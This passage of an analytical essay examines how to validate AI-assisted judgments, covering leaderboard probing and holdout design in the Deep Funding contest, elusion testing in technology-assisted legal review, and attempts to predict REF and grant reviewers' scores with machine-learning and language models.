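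With more submissions, a contestant can recover individual answers. Suppose the leaderboard averages over 16 projects, the number whose originality scores the organisers later published, and an entry of all zeros scores 0.77. The contestant changes one project from 0 to 1, and the score becomes 0.7325. If the jury's answer for that project is y, the score should have changed by

(1 − 2y) / 16 = 0.7325 − 0.77 = −0.0375

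which gives y = 0.8. Repeating this for all 98 projects takes 99 submissions and reveals every answer on the leaderboard, without anyone looking at any software.

Omniacs worked less systematically, submitting random values and simple patterns, recording the scores, and using regression to decide what to try next. At the first level, it found that giving zero to roughly the last 30 projects on its list improved its score from 0.3626 to 0.3275, and concluded that jurors dislike spreading money over low-impact projects. But the leaderboard probably covered only some of the 98 projects, so its scores couldn't show what jurors thought of the rest.

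*Field Notebook* makes a similar mistake when it reports that originality has almost no correlation with a project's popularity, size or age. The jury's answers were hidden at the time, so these correlations were calculated from the supplied estimates and aren't direct evidence of what jurors value.

### What a private holdout can still reveal

The organisers held back some jury data for the final ranking, which they had apparently not published by early December 2026. That ranking should show who only copied the public answers. Achankun's entry will do very badly if the held-back data include many of the 48 projects it gave nothing, and bobs's three entries will probably get very different scores.

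A private holdout can't show how the AI influenced the jurors. If the hidden dependency weights also come from maintainers who corrected a pre-filled table, a contestant who submits the AI's weights unchanged will still match most of them. The organisers should report the score of the unchanged AI weights next to the winner's. If the winner barely beats that score, it has added little to the AI's starting point, even if its error is small.

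For the dependency data, the same AI weights set the starting market prices, filled in the maintainers' table and gave contestants their best clue. If the prices, the jury and the winning model end up agreeing, that will be much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent estimates.

### Limiting what a score gives away

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt showed in *The Ladder* (2015) that someone can easily exploit a leaderboard without learning anything about the task. In one version of their attack, the leaderboard scores entries on 100 yes-or-no verdicts. A contestant submits 101 lists of random answers. Whenever a list scores below 50, she reverses its answers, so each list matches about 54 verdicts. She then combines the 101 lists by majority vote on each question. The combined list matches about 79 of the 100 verdicts, but on new questions it is right half the time.

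Their remedy is to show a contestant a new score only if it beats her previous best by a set margin, and otherwise to repeat the old score. If her best is 55 and the margin is 5, a random list has about a 3% chance of reaching 60, so nearly all of her random submissions reveal nothing. Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the best displayed score then grows very slowly with the number of submissions. For k submissions and n test cases it is at most of the order of

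(ln(kn) / n)^(1/3)

With 10,000 test cases and 62 submissions, this is about 0.11. With GG24's 16 originality scores, it is about 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the guarantee would be practically worthless. The method would still have slowed the attacks on GG24, but even with it, 16 answers are too few for a good test set.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues (2015) proposed a reusable holdout for researchers who have their own training data. The researcher calculates a result on the training data, and a program compares it with the same calculation on the holdout. If the two are close, the program returns only the training result, so the researcher learns almost nothing new about the holdout. If they differ, the program returns the holdout result with some random noise, which it can do only a fixed number of times. A researcher who isn't overfitting can therefore check a great many results. This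 too needs a fairly large holdout, because the noise has to be big enough to hide individual cases and small enough to leave the result useful.

GG24's organisers had the much simpler option of closing the contest before releasing any answers. Releasing them during the contest let contestants check their methods properly and removed the head start of those who had probed the leaderboard. But the organisers could have achieved both by publishing the trial's verdicts for practice and withholding GG24's for the test.

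Collecting the answers only after submissions close is safer still. *K Prize round one closed; what's next* (Konwinski, 2025) describes doing this in a contest for AI systems that write code, with $1 million for the first open-source system to score above 90%. Konwinski began collecting the test set only after 616 teams had entered and submissions had closed. Deep Funding could ask jurors for a new batch of verdicts after its deadline. Contestants might still guess which projects the jurors would judge, but could not copy the jurors' verdicts or work them out from a score.

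### Getting some judgments without the AI

New verdicts collected through Verdict would still reflect its suggestions. The organisers could measure the effect by hiding the recommendation on a random half of each juror's pairs. Comparing each juror with herself is better than dividing 20 jurors into two small groups whose members may differ in other ways. GG24 had only about 200 comparisons between projects, which would be just enough to detect a large effect, but a smaller one could easily go unnoticed. For example, if jurors agreed with the AI on 79 of 100 pairs with the recommendation and 65 of 100 without it, the difference would be 14 percentage points, give or take 12.

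The verdicts given without a recommendation would also be the right ones for testing models. Organisers could still use the assisted verdicts for training, or for decisions where they think the suggestions help. But for the unassisted verdicts they would have to rewrite the summaries, which are based on the same ranking as the recommendation and would still influence jurors. A model that isn't given the project's rank could write them, with instructions to report facts such as the number of users and avoid promotional language.

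Alternatively, a juror could answer first, see the recommendation, and then keep or change her answer, with the app recording both answers. This takes more of her time, but each comparison then gives an independent judgment and shows how the recommendation affected it. If jurors who change their answers can point to a fact they had missed, the recommendations are probably useful. If they mostly move towards the AI without giving a reason, the organisers should rely on the first answers.

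Maintainers can't reasonably fill in 70 weights before they see the AI's, but most of the money goes to the top few dependencies. Maintainers could pick their five most important dependencies from an alphabetical list and roughly divide the money among them before the AI suggests weights for the rest.

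## Legal document review: choosing what people check and sampling what the model discarded

Deep Funding's organisers decide for themselves how many verdicts to collect and how much to publish about them, but lawyers who use a model to search a client's files may have to defend the same choices to an opponent and a judge. In American civil lawsuits, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents, which may mean searching millions of emails. In technology-assisted review, lawyers label some documents as relevant or not, and a model uses the labels to rank or classify the rest.

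The evaluators in these cases have a conflict of interest. They work for the side the documents might embarrass, so the opponent has reason to distrust their labels as well as the model.

Peck (2012) was the first American judge to approve the method in a published opinion, *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. Women working in public relations had sued their employer, MSL, for discrimination, and MSL had about three million emails to search. At its estimate of $5 per document, reading them all would have cost $15 million. MSL proposed to train a model and then review only the 40,000 documents the model ranked highest, for $200,000. Peck called this a "pig in a poke" because nobody could yet know how many important documents ranked below the cut-off.

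Having people read every document would also have missed some relevant ones. Peck cites research in which human reviewers agreed with each other only 70–75% of the time. He also describes a 1985 experiment in which experienced searchers using keywords believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but had found 20% on average.

### How active learning works

In active learning, the current model chooses which documents people label next:

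1. Lawyers label a starting batch, called the seed set, which they often find with a keyword search.
2. They train a model on the labels, and it estimates how likely each remaining document is to be relevant.
3. The software uses these estimates to pick another batch.
4. Lawyers label that batch and retrain the model.
5. They repeat the last three steps until they decide to stop.

Two common ways to pick the batch are uncertainty sampling and relevance feedback. Suppose the model gives four documents a 97%, 72%, 51% and 4% chance of being relevant. Uncertainty sampling picks the one at 51%, because its label will help the model most in separating relevant documents from irrelevant ones. Relevance feedback picks the one at 97%, because the aim is to find relevant documents quickly.

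The choice of which documents people check affects how much is left to the model. Lawyers who use relevance feedback throughout, a method called continuous active learning, read every document they hand over, so the model's ranking determines only which documents go unread. Lawyers who use uncertainty sampling stop training the model at some point and use it to classify the whole collection. They usually read the documents it selects, but could hand them over unread.

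### The 2014 comparison

In their 2014 paper *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, Cormack and Grossman compared these methods with training on randomly chosen documents. They used eight collections, four from a research competition and four from real legal matters. Each had roughly 290,000 to 1.1 million documents, of which between 0.25% and 3.92% were relevant. Cormack and Grossman simulated a reviewer by replaying labels from earlier reviews, including the mistakes. For each method, the simulated reviewer labelled documents in batches of 1,000.

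They measured how many documents the reviewer had to read, during and after training, to find 75% of the relevant ones. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that a review finds.

| Method | Documents read, with the best stopping point for training | Documents read, if training stopped at 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous active learning | 4,000–18,000 | Training never stops |
| Uncertainty sampling | 5,000–18,000 | 5,000–237,000 |
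| Random training documents | 7,000–99,000 | 9,000–521,000 |

Uncertainty sampling nearly matched continuous active learning, but only when Cormack and Grossman chose the stopping point with hindsight. In practice, lawyers would have to guess that point, and a bad guess could be very expensive.

Cormack and Grossman show that a random training set can miss every relevant document of one type, although many lawyers had argued that training documents must be random to avoid biasing the model. Their example is a collection of 1,000,000 emails and 100,000 spreadsheets, with 1% of each relevant. A random training set of 1,100 documents would contain about 100 spreadsheets, and there is a 37% chance that none of them would be relevant. The model might then classify all spreadsheets as irrelevant. In one of the eight collections, a random seed set contained only two relevant documents, and continuous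 active learning then needed 637,000 documents to reach 75% recall, compared with 6,000 when it started from a keyword search.

The simulation probably overstates every method's recall somewhat. For the four real matters, a document counted as relevant only if the original lawyers had produced it, so a method's recall did not fall when it failed to find relevant documents that the lawyers had also missed.

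Later research mostly supported the result. *Finding Better Active Learners for Faster Literature Reviews* (2016) reports that continuous active learning had performed best in every controlled study to date. However, *Empirical Evaluations of Active Learning Strategies in Legal Document Review* (2019) found that the strategy popular among lawyers identifies useful training documents quickly but becomes less effective as the review goes on. Many lawyers now use language models that follow written instructions, so they no longer have to choose training documents, but they still have to find out what the model missed.

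### Why the documents a model chooses can't test it

Labels from active learning are a misleading measure of the model's accuracy. With uncertainty sampling, lawyers see the documents on which the model is close to guessing. The model may be wrong about nearly half of these and still be right about 98% of the collection.

Relevance feedback can make recall look too high. Suppose lawyers read the 20,000 highest-ranked documents and find 5,000 relevant ones. They have found every relevant document among those they read, but that would be true however bad the model was. Recall also depends on how many relevant documents remain among those they didn't read.

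Lawyers often look at how quickly relevant documents run out. If the latest batch of 1,000 contains three relevant documents, and the model ranked those 1,000 above everything that remains, later batches of that size should contain even fewer. But relevant emails would run out in the same way if the model wrongly ranked all spreadsheets at the bottom. Cormack and Grossman find it hard to imagine such an error lasting through continuous active learning, since finding one relevant spreadsheet would lead the model to rank similar ones higher. The error could last, though, if the relevant spreadsheets had almost no words in common with the relevant emails.

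To rule this out, lawyers need a random sample of the documents they are about to discard.

### The elusion test

The elusion rate is the share of discarded documents that are relevant. Lawyers estimate it by reading a random sample of the discarded documents.

Suppose they discard 500,000 documents, read 1,500 of them at random and find nothing relevant. If the true elusion rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1500. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

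(1 − p)^1500 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/1,500 = 0.2%

By the rule of three, after n checks with no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Here, up to 1,000 relevant documents may remain.

Whether 1,000 is a lot depends on how many the review found:

| Relevant documents found | Lowest recall consistent with the test |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | 95% |
| 5,000 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 500 | 33% |

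Finding nothing relevant in a sample of the same size is therefore reassuring in a case with many relevant documents but nearly useless in a case with few. A review that found 500 relevant documents would need a sample of about 9,000, with nothing relevant in it, to show that its recall was at least 75%. Even if it had missed only 50, for a recall of 91%, it would have a 59% chance of failing that test because at least one of them turned up in the sample.

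These figures also assume that the lawyers recognise every relevant document in the sample. If they recognise only three in four, the upper bound rises from 1,000 missed documents to about 1,330.

Some lawyers agree on a maximum elusion rate without considering recall. In July 2026, the parties in the California case *James v. Cerebras* agreed to sample the documents that the AI excludes, with a margin of error of 2 percentage points, and they expect an elusion rate of no more than 3%, according to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026). But in seven of Cormack and Grossman's eight collections, fewer than 3% of all documents were relevant, so a model that discarded every document in those collections would have met this limit. The limit is stricter if the parties first use search terms to remove most of the irrelevant documents,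 but a minimum recall would be a better requirement.

### Testing until the model passes

An elusion test can also mislead if lawyers repeat it. Suppose 0.2% of the discarded documents are relevant, so a random sample of 1,500 has a 5% chance of containing none of them. If the lawyers test a fresh sample after each of ten batches, and the rate hardly changes, there is a 40% chance that at least one sample will contain no relevant documents. They could then stop and report only that result.

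They can avoid this by deciding in advance when to test, or by making each test harder to pass. To keep the overall risk at 5% with ten tests, they would need about 2,650 documents in each sample instead of 1,500. Once they use the relevant documents from a failed test to improve the model, they need a new sample for the next test.

### How much checking courts have required

In *Da Silva Moore*, the parties agreed on a sample of 2,399 documents, enough to estimate any percentage to within 2 points. MSL's senior lawyers labelled one such sample for training and added documents from keyword searches. They would then train the model in seven rounds, reading at least 500 documents in each, and finally read a random sample of 2,399 documents the model had discarded. MSL promised to show the plaintiffs every non-privileged document it read in this process, including the irrelevant ones. This was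 probably the most useful part of the plan, because it let the plaintiffs check the labels.

The plaintiffs complained that nobody had said how many relevant documents the final sample could contain before the review would count as a failure. Peck replied that it was too early to decide, because one very important email might justify retraining the model, while several that repeated known facts might not matter. He was right that recall gives every relevant document equal weight. But unless the parties set a limit in advance, each side can argue for whatever standard suits it once it knows the result. They could have set a limit and still agreed that a single crucial email would reopen the search.

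*District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding* reports that a higher judge upheld Peck's orders in April 2012. In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* in 2015, Peck called it "black letter law" that courts would let a party use such software on its own documents. But courts did not settle on a standard for checking the results. According to *Vetting and Validation of AI Enabled Tools*, no organisation certified the tools or a procedure for validating them as of January 2021.

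JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* describes a June 2025 decision in a lawsuit by passengers against Uber. The court let the company examine samples of the plaintiffs' social media activity and dispute their lawyers' decisions about what was relevant. A year later, the Federal Trade Commission wanted to see how Uber had trained its own model. eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) reports that the judge ordered Uber to hand over 300 random documents that the company had labelled irrelevant. If the commission finds no mistakes among them, up to 1% of those labels could still be wrong. The sample is a good check on the lawyers' labelling, but it doesn't measure how many relevant documents the model missed.

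The judge refused to raise Uber's recall target from 75% to 85%. If there are 10,000 relevant documents, the higher target would mean finding another 1,000. In Cormack and Grossman's experiments, relevant documents became scarcer from about 70% recall, so those 1,000 would probably take much more work to find than the same number earlier.

### When a language model makes the final decision

In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case, LinkedIn used 25 search strings to reduce its files to 204,444 documents. A language model would then decide which were relevant, and people would check samples from each category. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* explains that the plaintiffs asked for the elusion estimates, the error rates and the number of human reviewers, but never challenged letting the model make the final decisions.

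Judge Laurel Beeler refused in June 2026. The parties' agreement required LinkedIn only to disclose that it was using such software, and she held that the plaintiffs needed evidence of a specific deficiency before they could investigate the review itself. DLA Piper (2026), the law firm where Peck now works, sees the decision as extending the principles in *Da Silva Moore*. But MSL had agreed to show its opponents far more than LinkedIn did.

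The ruling requires the plaintiffs to show a deficiency before they can see the result of the elusion test, which is the most direct way to discover that documents are missing. They may still notice gaps, such as a reply to an email that LinkedIn never produced, but the absence of an entire conversation is hard to notice. Courts have good reasons to avoid a second lawsuit about how each side searched its files, but LinkedIn was already checking samples, so reporting the results would have added little work.

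Nor would an elusion test of the model's discards cover documents that the search strings had removed. If the strings keep 80% of the relevant documents and the model finds 90% of those, the overall recall is

0.80 × 0.90 = 72%

A test on the 204,444 documents could show only the 90% figure. Beeler allowed the search strings because the plaintiffs had not shown that any of them was too narrow. To measure the whole process, LinkedIn would also have to sample the documents the strings excluded.

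Parties can get more information by negotiating for it at the start, as ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) stresses in comparing this case with *Cerebras*. In *Cerebras*, the parties must disclose the model, its version and all its instructions, and report any change to the instructions within three business days. After such a change, an earlier test may no longer describe how the model behaves. Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026), in *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, advise lawyers to treat these instructions as confidential legal work, but note that courts have not settled whether they are. A federal court in Connecticut has already ordered one party to hand them over, according to Favro's *Court Issues Production Order for AI Search Prompts*.

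British practice is more cautious. ComplexDiscovery reports that in December 2025 the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal accepted AI review where it assists people and is rigorously checked, but doubted that language models could handle the complexity of the case before it.

The financial pressure to use AI models is strong. In *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey*, Robinson (2026) found that of the 23 respondents who priced both AI and lawyer review, 18 put AI in a lower price band. Some of the savings could pay for larger test samples. At MSL's $5 per document, a sample of 1,500 would cost $7,500.

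### A few hundred labels for unsafe adverts

Google Research reported in 2025 that active learning could greatly reduce the number of labels needed to train a language model to recognise unsafe adverts. A blog post by joejoe1313 (2025), *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, summarises the method. A language model first labels a large pool of adverts. Software then groups similar adverts and finds where those labelled safe overlap with those labelled unsafe. Experts label only these confusing cases, then the researchers retrain the model and repeat the process.

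After five or six rounds, they had used 250 to 450 expert labels in place of about 100,000 from crowdworkers. That is roughly a 220- to 400-fold reduction, far less than the 10,000-fold reduction in the title. The larger model, with 3.25 billion parameters, agreed with the experts 55–65% better when trained on the expert labels than when trained on the crowdworkers' labels.

That improvement is in Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

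κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters when most adverts are harmless. If 95% are safe, a model that calls every advert safe will agree with the experts 95% of the time, but its kappa will be 0. A 60% improvement could mean a rise from 0.40 to 0.64, which is large but well short of perfect agreement. If the researchers measure kappa on the confusing adverts, it is weak evidence of how the model handles ordinary ones.

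Using so few labels also requires experts who agree with each other. KOCPC, a technology site, reports that Google needed a kappa above 0.8 between experts to do better than the crowd. The 63% agreement between Deep Funding's jurors on core projects corresponds to a kappa of about 0.26. By that standard, Deep Funding would need more jurors per pair, or clearer questions, before it could expect a similar reduction in labels.

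### Applying this to funding

Lawyers can hope to agree on relevance because the opponent's written requests define it. Peck cites a study by Grossman and Cormack that attributed only 5% of disagreements between reviewers to close questions of relevance, and most of the rest to human error. More careful reading should therefore reduce these disagreements. But two Deep Funding jurors can both read everything about a project and still disagree about what it deserves, so there is no agreed set of deserving projects from which to calculate recall.

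A fund also has a fixed total, whereas a lawyer who finds another relevant email can add it to the others. If jurors discover that a project with 1% of a fund deserves 5%, the organisers have to cut every other project's share by about 4%, even for projects that jurors have already checked and approved.

An elusion test of small recipients would also have to consider how much money the missed recipients deserve. Suppose a model gives 4,000 minor dependencies a combined 5% of a fund. Jurors compare a random 200 of them with a project that gets 0.1% of the fund, and find none that deserves more. By the rule of three, up to 60 of the 4,000 might still deserve more than 0.1% each. Together those 60 would deserve over 6% of the fund, more than the model gave to all 4,000.

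The test is much better suited to yes-or-no decisions, such as the trial's winning model's rejection of 121 new projects for GG24. The organisers could agree on the criteria for including a project and have jurors check a random sample of 30 rejected projects. If none of the 30 should have been included, the organisers could be about 95% confident that the model had wrongly excluded no more than 10 of the 121.

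## Research assessment and grants: predicting reviewers' scores

In the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF), experts score every piece of work that universities submit, so researchers can compare a model's predictions with human scores for whole subjects instead of a small sample. The exercise takes place every several years, with panels in 34 subject areas. The UK's funding bodies use the results to help decide how to divide about £2 billion a year, according to REF 2029's *Guidance on Submissions* (2025). Over 1,000 experts took part in the 2021 exercise, rating each piece of work from zero to four stars.

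Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting article quality scores with machine learning*, started with the panels' provisional scores for 148,977 journal articles. They excluded duplicates, articles with very short abstracts, and articles too recent to have useful citation counts, leaving 84,966. They also merged the scores from zero to two stars, none of which earn funding, so the models predicted one of three levels.

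The models used up to 1,000 pieces of information about each article, including its citations, journal, authors' records, and words and phrases from its title and abstract. They were not given the full text. In each subject, the researchers trained 32 kinds of model on half of the articles and tested them on the other half.

### Accuracy by subject

A model that always predicts the commonest score can look accurate, as with the mostly harmless adverts, so Thelwall and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement over this baseline a model achieved:

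(accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The best result was 42%, with an accuracy of 72%. This implies that always predicting the commonest score would have been right about 52% of the time. In most of the arts, humanities and social sciences, the models did little or no better than the baseline. The correlations between predicted and actual scores show the same pattern:

| Subject | Articles | Correlation |
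|---|---|---|
| Clinical medicine | 7,274 | 0.56 |
| Economics | 1,083 | 0.51 |
| Chemistry | 2,314 | 0.51 |
| Physics | 3,617 | 0.47 |
| Engineering | 12,511 | 0.27 |
| Law | 1,166 | 0.10 |
| Philosophy | 426 | 0.07 |
| Art and design | 665 | 0.03 |

Engineering had the most articles but only a modest correlation, so more training data would probably not have fixed the problem. The full report to the funding bodies, *Can REF output quality scores be assigned by AI?* (2022), explains that the models seem to have used the text mainly to recognise prestigious journals. That works only in subjects where panels tend to prefer articles in those journals.

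### Letting the model choose what panels read

The researchers also tried active learning. Panels would score a random 10% of articles, then the 10% for which the model's predictions were least certain, and so on until its predictions for the remaining articles were at least 85% accurate. The researchers chose 85% as a rough estimate of human accuracy. When a panel separately assessed the same article submitted by two universities, its two scores agreed about 86% of the time.

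Seven of the 12 most predictable subjects reached the target. People still had to score 70% of the articles in chemistry, 80% in clinical medicine and 90% in the other five. The models would have scored 3,688 articles, about one in 40 of the journal articles in the REF. In Google's work on unsafe adverts, active learning had reduced the number of labels needed several hundredfold.

In a real exercise, nobody would have human scores for the remaining articles, so panels would have to check a random sample to confirm that the model had reached 85% accuracy. If they checked 100 of the 697 remaining chemistry articles and found 15 errors, the true error rate could be from about 9% to 23%. A more precise check would use up much of the time saved.

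### Why errors matter more to a small department

The REF publishes results for departments, not individual articles, so some prediction errors cancel out. The correlation between universities' actual and predicted average scores per article was 0.895 in clinical medicine and 0.664 in mathematics. For total scores, the correlation in clinical medicine was 0.998, but most of that comes from differences in how many articles universities submit. A university that submits ten times as many articles will have a much higher total under almost any model.

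Suppose a four-star article earns 1 unit of funding and a three-star article 0.25, as in the researchers' calculations. A model is wrong about 30% of articles, and each time it confuses three stars with four, equally often in each direction. The typical error in a department's average over n articles is then

√(0.3 × 0.75²) / √n ≈ 0.41 / √n

The typical error in average funding per article is about 0.02 units for a large department with 400 articles and 0.13 units for a small one with 10. If the average article earns 0.5 units, the large department's funding for these articles will typically be wrong by 4% and the small department's by 26%. In the real data, training a model on half of the older articles and predicting the rest would have changed small departments' overall scores by up to 8%. Changes of up to 2% were more common for the largest submissions.

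Other errors don't cancel out, even in a large department. If all 100 of a department's articles deserve four stars, every mistake lowers its score. With 15 mistakes it would lose at least 15 × 0.75 = 11.25 units, or 11% of its funding for those articles. A department whose articles all deserve three stars would gain 0.75 units from each mistake upwards and lose only 0.25 from each mistake downwards. Thelwall and colleagues found that the models tended to disadvantage larger universities and those with higher scores.

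Reviewers would also make errors if they had less time. For large institutions in the most predictable subjects, using the models changed the results less than having panels score half of the articles and doubling the totals. Comparing the models with reduced panel scoring is fairer if the funding bodies have already decided to cut the panels' work.

### Why the researchers advised against it

Thelwall and colleagues recommended only a pilot alongside the next REF. The time saved was small, and the articles the models could score reliably were probably ones an expert could score quickly. Panel members in the focus groups said they assign articles by expertise, so a batch chosen by a model might overload one specialist. They also spend most of a summer reading and need to know their full allocation at the start.

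One panel with unusually high agreement suggested that a model might need to be 90% or even 95% accurate, more than the 86% that the researchers estimated for people. The higher standard may be reasonable, since a model can make the same mistake about every article of a certain kind, while different experts' mistakes are more scattered.

The researchers also worried about incentives. If journals, citations and large teams raised the predicted score, universities might push academics towards prestigious journals, add authors who had contributed little, or arrange for colleagues to cite each other. The REF tells its panels to ignore journals' citation rankings, and a model that relied on them would undermine that instruction.

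The funding bodies would also have to retrain the model for each exercise, using a new sample scored by the panels. The number of four-star articles rose by 60% between the 2014 and 2021 exercises, so a model that had learned the 2014 standard would probably have been too harsh in 2021.

### Generative AI and the next REF

Language models can assess the text itself, which should help in subjects where citations are uninformative. Testing this on REF articles is difficult because the 2021 scores were confidential and the researchers had to delete them in 2022. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025) notes that most large studies since then have used a department's average score in place of each article's own score. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) uses one author's own estimates of the scores for 3,000 articles, so a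 model that matches them agrees with one person's view of what a panel would say.

The REF does publish scores for departments' research environments, based partly on statements that combine prose and figures. In *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2025) had a small ChatGPT model score these statements. Its correlation with the panels' scores was above 0.7 in 14 of the 34 subjects and between 0.6 and 0.7 in another 13. In the one subject where they compared several models, ChatGPT 5 reached 0.81, against 0.68 for the small model. They still doubt that the scores are close enough to hand the task to a model. A model could also match the panels' scores well by favouring large, rich departments, if the panels do the same.

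For now, REF 2029 is "a process of expert review". Universities must submit their work by November 2028, and panels will assess it during 2029. In December 2026, an official at Research England, which manages the exercise, warned that the "social acceptability" of using AI in it would be a large challenge, according to Times Higher Education's *REF ‘not the place’ to experiment with AI assessment* (2026).

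In the University of Bristol's *Report reveals potential of AI to help UK Higher Education sector*, Richard Watermeyer, who led a study of AI in research assessment for Research England, says that people already use generative AI widely but quietly to prepare for the REF, and that many expect panellists to use it too. Research Information's *Scepticism over increased use of AI in research assessment* reports that the same study found widespread scepticism and recommended national oversight. Universities are making their own rules in the meantime. The University of Liverpool's *Assessment, REF and KEF preparation*, for example, allows AI to help with drafting but not with decisions about research quality.

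If panellists consult a chatbot without recording it, their scores will be a poor test of AI for the same reason that the Deep Funding jurors' AI-assisted verdicts are.

### Scoring grant applications

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees most public research grants, forbids its reviewers to enter any part of an application into generative AI (*Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*). But it gave researchers access to 2,267 applications from 2023 on a secure system cut off from the internet. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) compared six models' scores with those of the original reviewers and of the panels that later chose which projects to fund.

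The models had to be small enough to run on that system, so the results are a weak guide to what the strongest models could do. The models also saw only two sections of each application. The best model was Google's Gemma 3 27B, with ten scores per application averaged over differently worded instructions. Its scores correlated at 0.26 with the average reviewer score and 0.17 with the average panel score. DeepSeek R1 32B and Qwen 3 32B, which reason before answering, were consistently worse at matching reviewers, and the smallest version of Gemma was much worse.

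The next table compares Gemma with individual people in each funding call. Two calls came from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and two from the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC).

| Call | Applications | Gemma and a reviewer | Two reviewers | Gemma and a panellist | Two panellists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPSRC 1 | 524 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| EPSRC 2 | 709 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
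| ESRC 1 | 282 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| ESRC 2 | 752 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Gemma predicted a reviewer's score nearly as well as another reviewer did, but this is a low standard. Given two applications, it would pick the one with the higher average reviewer score only 57% to 61% of the time.

Panellists agreed with each other much more than reviewers did. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that panellists may interpret the scale more consistently. But they also see the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, so some of their agreement probably comes from having read the same opinions.

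Thelwall and colleagues summarise an earlier study of 142 Swedish medical proposals from 1994 that gave similar results. When the models were given the full text, their scores' correlation with experts' scores was 0.24 for Gemma, 0.25 for Qwen and 0.12 for DeepSeek R1 32B. Gemma's correlation was higher, at 0.33, when it was given only titles and summaries, so more text does not always help these models.

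### How much agreement is possible

Reviewers' disagreement, like that of Deep Funding's jurors, limits how well any model can predict their scores. Suppose each score combines an opinion that reviewers share with an independent personal error. If two reviewers' scores have a correlation of r, no model can have a correlation above √r with a single reviewer's scores. For the average of k reviewers, the ceiling is

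√(k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r))

In the UKRI data, r averages 0.24, so the highest possible correlation is about 0.49 with one reviewer and 0.70 with the average of three. Gemma's correlations of 0.19 and 0.26, respectively, are both a little under 40% of those maximums. This suggests a correlation of about 0.38 with the reviewers' shared opinion, compared with 0.49 for a single reviewer.

This gives a rough way to judge Thelwall and colleagues' suggestion that a model might replace one reviewer. The average of three reviewers would have a correlation of 0.70 with the shared opinion. Dropping one reviewer would lower it to 0.62, and adding Gemma would raise it to 0.66, if Gemma's errors are independent of the reviewers'. So the model would recover about half of that loss.

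A panel's shared opinion may be wrong, and another panel may disagree with it. In the REF, when two subject panels assessed the same article, they gave it the same score only about 54% of the time. A model that perfectly copied one panel would therefore disagree with the other on nearly half of these articles. Thelwall and colleagues warn that where a field has rival schools of thought and the panel represents only one, AI would learn and repeat that school's prejudices.

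### Flagging weak proposals for people to check

The Spanish foundation "la Caixa" uses language models for a more limited task. According to Thelwall and colleagues, the models identify proposals unlikely to succeed, and people quickly review these to guard against mistakes before the foundation rejects them. If a model wrongly passes a weak proposal, the foundation wastes some reviewing time but can still reject it later.

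The human check is essential if the model is no better than Gemma. Suppose a funder gets 100 proposals and flags the worst 20 using a model whose scores have a correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two of the flagged proposals would be among the 20 that reviewers rate highest, compared with four if the proposals were flagged at random.

The checkers may defer to the model, as the labelling experiments with AI suggestions showed. The funder could mix in some unflagged proposals without telling the checkers which ones the model flagged. If they reject flagged and unflagged proposals equally often, the model's flags are not helping.

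Stanford Impact Labs, which funds research on social problems, tested a more elaborate system. The funder receives over 70 initial proposals a year, and generalist reviewers choose about 15 for experts to examine. Its *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes how AI agents researched each proposal and then compared proposals in pairs over a thousand times, producing a ranking and written reasons. This took two days and cost about $200, compared with $3,000 for the usual process.

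On more than 200 applications from the previous four years, the AI did as well as the generalist reviewers at identifying the proposals that Stanford had eventually funded. This comparison favours the reviewers, because a proposal could get funding only if they had shortlisted it. It may also favour the AI, because funded projects tend to leave traces such as announcements and publications, which a model might have seen in training or found while researching the proposal. Stanford Impact Labs mentions no safeguard against this.

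Its second test was better protected from hindsight. During the 2025–26 round, staff assessed proposals as usual, then saw the AI reports before settling the final shortlist. The reports matched many of their assessments, included points that reviewers had missed, and influenced decisions on marginal proposals. Because staff had formed their own views first, they could see what the AI had changed. Judging whether the decisions improved will require results from the projects, and the rejected ones may never be carried out.

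### Learning how reviewers weigh their criteria

Many reviewers rate several criteria before giving an overall score. A model can learn how they combine these ratings, which helps show what they value and where one reviewer differs from the rest.

The usual method is linear regression, which gives each criterion a fixed weight. Suppose one paper gets 4 for contribution and 1 for soundness, and another gets 2 for both. With equal weights, the first paper scores higher, 5 to 4. But a reviewer who judges a paper by its weakest point would prefer the second, and no pair of fixed weights can match that rule for every paper.

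Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, assume only that a higher mark on a criterion never lowers the overall score. Their method looks for a rule that satisfies this condition and minimises

error in predicting overall scores + λ × distance from a linear rule

A very large λ gives a result close to ordinary linear regression, while a λ of zero allows any rule that meets the condition. The method fits part of the reviews with different values of λ and keeps the value that best predicts the rest. Kitch and Shah prove that the estimation error shrinks towards zero for any rule of this kind as the amount of data grows, and that the method does nearly as well as linear regression when the true rule is linear.

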